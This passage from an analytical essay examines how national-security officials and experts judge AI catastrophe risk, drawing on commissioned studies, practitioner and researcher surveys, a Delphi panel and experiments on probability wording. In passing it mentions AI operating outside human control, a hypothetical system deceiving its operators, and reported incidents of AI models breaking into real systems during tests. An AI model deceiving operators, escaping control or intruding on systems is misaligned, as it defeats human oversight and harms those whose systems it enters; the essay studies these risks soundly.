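Gladstone's study came closest to a real decision, but the State Department did not answer when Time asked whether it had added AI to the list of risks it monitors. Congress has not created the licensing agency that Gladstone's plan called for, and policy has since moved the other way. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which describes an administration pursuing rapid growth in the industry. Gladstone's plan also called for tighter controls on chip exports, but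 the US had introduced such controls before the company began its work, so they are poor evidence of its influence.

The State Department's sponsorship got the study noticed. News coverage stressed it, and without it a four-person company would have struggled to get an extinction warning onto CNN. But paying for a study shows only that an office wanted an answer, and as soon as reporters called, the department said the study's views were not its own.

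Vermeer's study had RAND's reputation, a sober tone and a hypothesis that could have turned out false, but no particular official was waiting for the result. Its conclusion also gives a budget-holder little to act on. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* states that extinction in general "cannot be ruled out", which is about as much as RAND concluded about AI. A minister could not use either statement to decide whether to spend more on AI than on supervolcanoes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Vermeer's study, so it has at least reached other experts.

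The study by Willis and colleagues was more certain to reach officials, because Congress had ordered the assessment and the federal emergency agency had to respond to it. It covered AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's newsletter item *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) presented all six as threats that could set back civilisation, so readers could consider the section on AI without first accepting an argument about superintelligence. Being assessed alongside familiar threats is probably the easiest way for an unfamiliar risk to get government attention, though inclusion in a required assessment does not guarantee funding.

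Practical advice spreads more widely than arguments about extinction. When Axios explained the extinction warnings to its readers in September 2026, the RAND work it cited was a later report listing nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Mitre and Predd's paper has been useful to other strategists and appears in the bibliography of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence.

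No public record shows that any of these studies changed a government decision. They may have had undisclosed effects, since officials rarely name the documents that persuade them and much of the relevant paperwork is classified.

The Harris brothers seem to have adjusted to their audience. Their later study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. It examined how the United States could build and protect a national superintelligence project, and how it could fail. Edouard Harris credits the change of mood in government mainly to *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which he says everyone in the relevant circles had read by the end of that year. Aschenbrenner had no government contract and no panel of interviewees, but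 he had worked at OpenAI, and he told officials that they were in a race with China.

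## What national-security practitioners say in surveys

Confidential surveys can get closer to what individual security officials believe than panel reports and commissioned studies, which record what a group or an office was willing to publish. But security officials seldom take part in them. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, persuaded 111 people from the US national-security world to answer more than 70 questions about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents named misuse as a leading threat more often than anything else, and that most expected human-level AI within a decade. Most also gave at least a 10% chance that AI would soon operate outside human control, but a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%.

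### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, including some to people whom participants had suggested. It collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and offered $150 to each person who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online.

Of the 111 practitioners and policymakers surveyed, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and half of those had at least ten years' service. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Defense Department, about a third at the State Department, a third in the Executive Office of the President and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the survey's authors, said her institute had found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National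 Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

The published results don't separate serving officials from former ones. They also provide little evidence about officials with no particular interest in AI, because 85% of respondents worked on its risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. A general who buys ships or a budget official who has never read a paper on AI may think quite differently, and these are often the people a warning has to persuade. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue.

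The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, which is a reason to read the questions carefully but not to dismiss the answers. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions. A funder's reputation can still affect who agrees to take part. In the foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that the sample size was meant to prevent bias in either direction. But a larger sample reduces only random error, and 1,000 people from the same networks would probably have leaned the same way.

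### Misuse ranks first

IST asked respondents to rank the top three threats AI poses to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72% of them. Automated disinformation came next with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems tied with the gradual ceding of human agency to AI at 39%.

This is roughly what the usual tests of a threat would predict, but 39% is a substantial minority for a danger with no enemy behind it. On a separate question about military AI, 62% ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle among their top three risks. That is also a loss of control, but in a form any officer would recognise.

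A ranking shows which risks officials prioritise, not how likely they think each one is. An official could think AI is more likely to escape control than to help a terrorist build a weapon, but still rank misuse first because it might happen sooner or because preventing it is their job. IST also showed every respondent the options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top.

### Forecasts of AGI

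IST described "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents' median best guess for their arrival was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median for the transition from there to "ASI-like" systems, which would significantly surpass humans in all domains, was 2038, though twenty respondents said that transition would never happen.

Less than ten years before this survey, JASON told the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest, and the White House expected AGI to be at least decades away. The survey covers different people, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind. But expecting AGI soon no longer makes someone seem eccentric in this part of the security establishment.

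Some respondents also seem to have had trouble with probabilities in their forecasts. IST asked for the dates by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. These dates should run from earliest to latest. Seventeen of the 111 gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10% date later than the 50% date, and another two gave all three in reverse. They may have misread the question, but an error by about one person in six is a reason to treat the numerical answers as approximate.

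### Three wordings and three levels of alarm

The survey contained three questions about the worst outcomes, and the answers seem at first to come from different groups of people.

| Event | Period | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | A number from 0 to 100 | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | A choice of ranges | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
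| AI causes human extinction | 50 years | A choice of ranges | A majority chose below 1% |

The different periods don't explain the pattern. A longer period gives an event more time to happen, so if only the periods had differed, extinction would have had the highest figure.

Most of the difference probably comes from the events themselves. "Outside human control" does not specify how many people die, how long the situation lasts or whether anyone can end it. A respondent who pictured a rogue program running loose for a weekend could reasonably answer 75%. Another who had in mind the strict definition in the International AI Safety Report 2026, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, might answer 15% while expecting the same future. The answers clustered at both ends rather than around the median, which could happen if people read the question in two ways or if they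 disagreed about what will happen. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

A respondent near the middle of the answers might give a 33% chance of AI outside human control and a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people. Even if every such catastrophe began with a loss of control, no more than about one loss of control in eleven would kill that many. The respondent's true figure must be lower, because AI-assisted terrorists could also cause a catastrophe. This respondent apparently thinks that large numbers of people would nearly always survive a loss of control, and perhaps reverse it.

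The answer format may also matter. Respondents who have to type a number often choose a round one, and few type 0.4. A list of ranges that includes "below 1%" reminds respondents that very small answers are possible.

The median answer of 33% counts as "unlikely" in the US table of estimative language, but the middle half of the answers ranges from "very unlikely" to "likely". Reporting only the median would hide the main result, which is that respondents disagreed. They were also split on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

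The Institute for Security and Technology made the control result sound more alarming when it publicised the survey. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a much stricter condition than the one in the full results. The release also says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. According to Mauro, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although at least half of them had put the chance at 33% or less. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, described the result more accurately, since 87% of respondents had given a figure of 10% or higher.

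### Estimates compared with personal limits

IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. About a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about a catastrophe by 2050. Of these, about 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower one. IST's headline figure of 61% combines the first two groups (34 of 56).

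Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in a few places that "most" respondents put the risk above their own limit, but 25 of 56, or 45%, chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit. Another nine chose the same range for both and are hard to classify. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" both times might have meant a risk of 4% and a limit of 2%, or the reverse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe the limit in two ways, as the most risk society should accept and as a level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. Under the second description, a risk in the same range as the limit is already too high.

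Of the 111 respondents, 25 (23%) clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit. Another 55 did not give two comparable answers, so it is unknown whether they thought the same. The 25 were not necessarily very alarmed. They include a respondent who thought a catastrophe had a 2% chance and wanted society to accept less than 1%, but not one who estimated 15% and would accept 20%.

At least 25 people who work on national security, most of them with government experience, think their country is accepting too high a risk of 10 million deaths. Ten million deaths is 10,000 times the UK threshold for a catastrophe. This group is too small to support a claim about the whole security establishment, but it shows that some people inside it hold this view.

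### The 239 who did not take part

About two-thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the survey. If people who worry about AI were more likely to complete the 40-minute survey, the results exaggerate how common their views are.

The 26% who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more amount to about 29 of the 111 respondents, assuming that nearly all of them answered the question. Among all 350 people invited, the share holding that view could range from about 8%, if none of the 239 who did not respond held it, to about 77%, if all of them did.

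The true share is probably closer to the low end than the high end, because people who think a subject is unimportant have less reason to fill in a long survey about it. But busy officials also ignore surveys on subjects they care about, and some may avoid giving opinions on sensitive matters even in confidence. Even a share of 8% would mean that about one in twelve of those invited saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster comparable to a world war. The calculation covers only the people IST chose to invite.

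### Dependence on vendors, and hype

One open-ended question asked about the most significant gap in the national-security community's understanding of AI, a wording that encouraged critical answers. Many respondents wrote that the government was slow and thought it had more time than it did. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Respondents also commonly complained that the government lacked the expertise to judge AI for itself and so depended on the companies selling it. They thought this could let companies shape policy for their own profit. Geller (2026) made this problem the headline of a report for a cybersecurity trade publication, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*. One respondent described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several complained that companies promised everything but their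 models failed in national-security work.

Without independent tests, officials who suspect that an AI company's warning is hype can't tell whether they're right. The company's reassurances are just as hard to check, but officials may find them easier to accept because reassurances don't require anyone to act.

Respondents mostly wanted the government to do its own testing. About three-quarters gave model testing and evaluation one of the two highest ratings for effectiveness against catastrophic risk, a larger share than for any other measure. Several feared that a "Manhattan Project" for AI would deepen the government's reliance on a few firms, and preferred that it share information with companies instead. The US-China commission had made such a project its top recommendation in 2024.

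### Warning signs that nobody has to act on

The House of Lords committee criticised the lack of agreed warning signs for the worst AI risks in 2024. Some of IST's respondents said that even if a sign appeared, the government has no threshold or procedure for deciding how to respond. One expected signals but doubted that officials would be ready for what followed. Others feared that agencies would gradually lose oversight by handing tasks to AI until nobody remembered how to do them or knew which backups had disappeared.

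According to the survey's summary, respondents "were clear" that no such procedure exists. In the detailed results, "a smaller but insistent group" worried about loss of control, and respondents noted the lack of a framework "just as often". The survey gives no percentage for either. The open questions were optional, and the team used language models to pick out themes before reading the answers, so this is good evidence that some practitioners see the problem, but not of how many do.

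IST also asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident. About half said it depended entirely on how operators had set up the system, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Only the 42 people who completed the optional cybersecurity section saw this question, so the 26% represents about eleven people. The survey closed shortly before the July and August incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests, and Tkeshelashvili expects those incidents would have changed the answers.

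### Practitioners who reject AGI as a concept

A vocal minority of respondents objected to the framing of the debate. One did not consider AGI or superintelligence useful ideas for making policy. Another argued that the government could improve its use of AI without taking a view on whether AGI was coming. Several thought that companies defined both terms to suit themselves and to attract investment.

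They have a point about definitions. "Human-level in all domains" is not a test that a system could pass or fail, and two people who both answer "2032" may expect very different machines. An official can also prepare for AI that finds flaws in software without deciding whether to call it general. But some dangers depend on a combination of abilities, and an official who has each ability assessed in a separate office might miss them. An example is the danger from a system that could write software, deceive its operators and plan over months.

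Respondents who reject the concept may still see danger in AI. One in this group thought that people were vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. Someone with this view might ignore a briefing about superintelligence but listen closely to one about unreliable software in a command centre, even if both described the same failure.

### Would officials act if they believed the warnings?

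Some people who follow AI policy in Washington doubt that officials believe the warnings. They argue that if the US government thought AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, it would send in the FBI immediately, so the absence of any raid is evidence that officials think the risk is small.

IST's results allow a rough test of a weaker version of this claim. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents preferred a balance, 29% leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it, and 32% favoured safety, including 12% who strongly prioritised it. In the same survey, 26% put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people at 10% or higher. Even if everyone who strongly prioritised safety belonged to that group, more than half of the group did not strongly prioritise safety.

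A sensible person might have good reason to hold both views. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the United States leads in AI and 15% if China does. A halt by the United States alone could then increase the danger. This official would want a joint halt or better safeguards, neither of which the FBI can deliver. The survey offers some support for this explanation, since 61% of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and only 10% opposed this.

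People with more power over AI also keep developing it despite estimating a high risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Axios. In September 2026, researchers at the same company gave double-digit odds that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Critics might say that continuing the work proves they don't believe their own estimates. They usually say that if they stopped, less careful developers would take their place. This argument has the same form as the official's argument about China, and is just as convenient for the person making it.

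The strong version of the claim, which concerns a 25% chance of extinction, remains untested. Most respondents put the chance below 1%, so few if any put it that high. Many were also former officials, who can't order any measures. Serving officials work within policies set by others, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A better test would be to ask serving officials which measures they would support at a 1%, 10% or 25% chance of extinction. IST has invited researchers to do more work with its data, so they could at least check whether the respondents with the highest estimates also wanted the strongest measures.

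For now, the lack of drastic action is weak evidence about what officials believe. It is also a reason to doubt that persuading them the danger is more likely would be enough to make them act, because they would also need to believe in a remedy.

### How AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024, published in a journal in 2025) is the best-known survey of the people who build and study AI. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

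The surveys don't establish that security practitioners worry less than AI researchers, even though most of IST's respondents put the chance of extinction below 1%. IST asked about extinction within 50 years, whereas the Grace survey of researchers set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive without any power over their future. An official who thought extinction very unlikely but permanent disempowerment fairly likely could have given a low answer to IST and a high one to Grace.

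Grace and colleagues also found that wording clearly affected the answers. They gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median answer was 10%, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI of any kind, even though the specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one. Spelling out a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. Officials can expect a similar effect when they move from a general question about AI risk to a briefing with a detailed story.

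Some researchers declined to take the survey because of its wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because many questions were written from the perspective of people who believe in existential risk. About 20,000 people were invited, and roughly 14% took part. If many sceptics also declined, the published risk figures are too high.

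Such an effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University, and their average answer before it began was 50.5%. The average was probably this high mainly because people who attend such an event are already worried, though the wording also differed slightly from Grace's and AI had advanced since 2023. IST's sample lies somewhere between that audience and a random selection of officials, but nobody knows exactly where.

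*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. An official who asks a leading engineer about loss of control may therefore get a first reaction rather than a considered view. Opinion may also be shifting. In a newer survey, covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is a stronger position than most of IST's respondents took, though IST asked them about a trade-off between speed and safety rather than a halt.

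### A panel that could change its answers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The team recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24.

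The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, and the estimate for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell from about 17% to 9%.

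These numbers look far more alarming than IST's and have a much earlier deadline, but "catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, whereas IST required more than 10 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks. The risks overlap heavily, so treating them as independent would wrongly turn a 10% chance of each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years.

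Selection is a problem here too. Of the 826 people the team could track, 20% completed the survey, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They add that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. The two surveys are also not entirely separate, because Tkeshelashvili is one of the Delphi study's many listed authors, most of whom contributed as panellists.

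The two groups agree on priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern among the Delphi experts, and misuse was the most common among IST's respondents. The experts also named national security as one of the three most vulnerable sectors. IST could borrow the Delphi method. If its respondents had seen each other's reasons for answering 15% or 75% on loss of control, they would have learned whether they disagreed about the future or only about what the question meant.

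### Legislators and officials outside the United States

All of IST's respondents were based in the United States, and surveys of comparable people elsewhere are scarce. In Britain, a YouGov poll of members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

The survey was done in June 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit and several generations of AI models, so it is weak evidence of what MPs think now. It also measured general attitudes, which can't be compared with a probability of catastrophe. But the low figure for understanding matches what IST's respondents wrote about senior American officials three years later.

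Running a survey like IST's in London, Brussels or Tokyo could show how much the American answers depend on rivalry with China. Officials in a country with no prospect of leading in AI have less to lose from a slowdown, so they might accept less risk to keep another country ahead, though they also have less power to impose a slowdown.

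## Experiments on probability, confidence and the wording of warnings

Surveys record what officials think about AI, but they can't show what makes a warning persuasive, because people who hear different warnings usually differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same message. Several teams have run such experiments with military officers and civilian officials, using cases about hostages, drones and terrorist plots rather than AI. Applying the results to AI assumes that officials treat uncertain claims about it in much the same way.

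### The same assessment in words and in numbers

Intelligence agencies have long worried that a percentage makes a guess look scientific. A 2007 US intelligence estimate said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested this worry on 407 national-security officials. If the worry is justified, officials who see numbers will support risky action more readily and feel less need for further information.

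At the National War College in Washington, 208 officials read invented cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. In one version of the rescue case, analysts thought it "likely" that three American aid workers were in a compound in Syria, and "very likely" that special forces would bring them out alive if they were there. Other officials read the same case with 65% and 80% in place of those words. Everyone then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, from 1 to 7.

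Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only this version of the rescue. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers therefore made officials less supportive of the raid and more supportive of waiting, the opposite of what the agencies feared.

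The War College results were much weaker. Across all the cases, numbers lowered support for action by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Support fell clearly (by 0.92) in the same version of the rescue, but in none of the other eight versions. Among 1,458 members of the public recruited online, numbers lowered support by 0.45 on average. Friedman and colleagues therefore have good evidence that numbers don't make officials more likely to support risky action, but their evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mostly from one hostage rescue.

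They leave open why numbers had this effect. Perhaps numbers are easier to combine. A 65% chance that the hostages are there, multiplied by an 80% chance of getting them out, gives a 52% chance of success, which is lower than "likely" followed by "very likely" suggests. If this is the reason, numbers could make some warnings about AI less alarming. Suppose a route to loss of control has four steps, and each has a 65% chance if the previous ones have happened. An analyst could truthfully call every step "likely", but the chance of all four is about 18%.

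It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI. Numbers made the officials less willing to approve a proposed action. In AI policy, the proposed action may be a restriction on developers, so an official who reacted the same way might be slower to impose it.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser then had the War College officials make their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The team scored the estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between an estimate and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a true statement a 75% chance scores 0.25 squared, or 0.0625.

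Officials who answered in percentages scored about 14% worse than those who chose from seven standard phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. Most of the gap came from the weakest estimators. It shrank to 5% when the researchers left out the worst quarter, and there was no clear gap among the better half. The gap also depended on how the researchers defined the phrases. They first counted "remote" as anything up to 14%, and the gap fell to 8% when they used the narrower official ranges. These results support training analysts before asking them for percentages more than they support banning percentages.

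### Calibration, and two minutes of training

If an official is well calibrated, 90% of the statements they consider 90% likely to be true turn out to be true. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman tested this with 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who took surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time.

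The cost of this is easy to work out for 100 such statements:

| Estimate given to all 100 statements | Score on the 57 true ones | Score on the 43 false ones | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 each | 0.81 each | 0.354 |
| 57% | 0.185 each | 0.325 each | 0.245 |
| 50% | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.250 |

The officials would have scored much better on these statements if they had given each one a 50% chance of being true. Across the surveys as a whole, 68% of officials had an average score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by doing that. They did have useful knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit. Even when they were certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

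Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short explanation, with a chart, of how overconfident earlier classes had been. They spent an average of two minutes on it and then scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen it (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. This is a good result for two minutes, though answering 50% to everything would still have scored better. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

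Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever statement they were judging. Some estimated the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100% at most, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. The same bias could affect the Institute for Security and Technology's median estimate of a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control. The institute could check by asking half of a future sample to estimate the chance that people would *keep* control. Without the bias, those answers should centre on about 67%.

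These were quick answers to survey questions, and formal intelligence work may be better. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Review by colleagues may correct or overcorrect individual overconfidence.

Friedman's results shouldn't be used to adjust estimates of AI catastrophe, because the right adjustment depends on the mix of questions. Statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, but many of the statements in the surveys were true. It doesn't follow that officials who put the chance of extinction below 1% are also too low. If an official gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand disasters that really had a chance of one in 10,000, the estimates would be far too high. Friedman's results are a reason for officials to be less sure about AI, but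 they don't show whether the officials' estimates are too high or too low.

### What officials hear in "low confidence"

Whether a government acts can also depend on analytic confidence, as distinct from probability. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

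Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use this case to argue that "confidence" mixes up three things: how much reliable evidence supports an estimate, how far reasonable people disagree about it, and how much it might change with further study. An estimate can do well on one and badly on another. For example, analysts may have very little evidence about whether two countries will go to war in ten years, but also know that another month of work won't tell them more.

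In August 2016, 223 officials at the National War College judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. Each case included a probability and three sentences, which covered how reliable the evidence was, how much analysts agreed, and how likely further study was to change the estimate. The researchers varied the probability and the sentences at random. Officials were more willing to act when the probability was higher, when analysts agreed, and when further study was unlikely to change the estimate. More reliable evidence seemed to have a similar effect, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

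The officials also rated how much they wanted to gather more information first, again from 1 to 7:

| | Analysts disagree | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Further study could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Further study is unlikely to change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when more study could help, whether or not the analysts agreed. Disagreement among the analysts still made them hesitate when more study was unlikely to help. This is discouraging for people who warn about AI, because experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI and show few signs of reaching agreement. An official who hears an accurate account of the debate will probably want to wait, even after learning that waiting may not resolve the disagreement.

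Of the three plans, the one to restrict air travel most resembles a proposal to restrict AI, since it would disrupt many people's lives to prevent an attack that might not be real. Its average support was 2.7 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the drone strike and 4.9 for the rescue. Friedman and Zeckhauser caution against reading much into overall levels of support, because an invented case leaves out most of the pressures on a real decision. But the gap is large, and it would be worth testing whether officials are equally reluctant to support a pause in AI training.

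An analyst writing about loss of control could report the three kinds of confidence separately, for example by stating that there is little direct evidence, that experts disagree, and that next year's tests of AI agents could change the estimate a great deal. The last point gives an official a reason to pay for the tests, which the label "low confidence" alone does not. Most people seem able to use the distinction, since 1,000 members of the public recruited online could also tell the three kinds apart when they made political forecasts.

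### How much information vague words lose

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, measures how much information such phrases lose. It uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers answered questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

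The volunteers had answered in percentages. The researchers rounded each answer to the midpoint of the range for the nearest official phrase, then measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Scale after rounding | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, "superforecasters" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases in current US guidance | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
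| Two categories, roughly "we judge" or not | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the contest. Their losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small that even modest rounding multiplied them.

The official phrases therefore do little harm for an ordinary forecaster. An agency does more harm when it reports only that it has "high confidence" in something, or only that "we judge" it to be true. But the forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues don't claim that the same precision is possible over many years. Rounding a forecast about the year 2100 may lose no information.

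### The case against numbers for AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody should use such long-range forecasts in policy. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and concludes that none works for extinction from AI.

The most common way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

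A forecaster can also work from a tested model. Astronomers have one for asteroids and can use it to calculate the odds of a large impact from the frequency of small ones, but AI has no comparable model. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but the comparison is shaky and doesn't address loss of control.

The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second forecaster is less accurate, but it would take on the order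 of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show this reliably.

That figure assumes the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, in which case the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. The average penalty on those events is about 0.00003, so across all events it is about 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single event by around 0.3, a million times as much, and averaging that out takes an enormous number of events.

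But the result holds only if the forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly 800 questions would be enough to tell them apart. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Someone who gives a 1% chance to 500 events that each have a one-in-a-million chance should expect about five of them to happen, and will almost certainly see none. So researchers could test whether a forecaster inflates small risks in general, but they couldn't show that the result applies to extinction. This makes the lack of a reference class a much more serious objection than the scoring rules.

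Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

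Their other main concern is democratic rather than statistical. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a strong feeling among some forecasters doesn't provide one. This seems right for a ban on releasing AI models, but it applies less to much of a defence ministry's work, because writing a contingency plan or paying for tests doesn't restrict anybody.

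### What remains when officials decline to estimate

Molly Hickman, who then worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, answered in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Nobody can hold that view without some idea of how large the risk is with restrictions and without them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can tell which of two risks is larger without measuring either, as they can with two hills, but then they would owe sceptics the sort of justification that they demand from forecasters.

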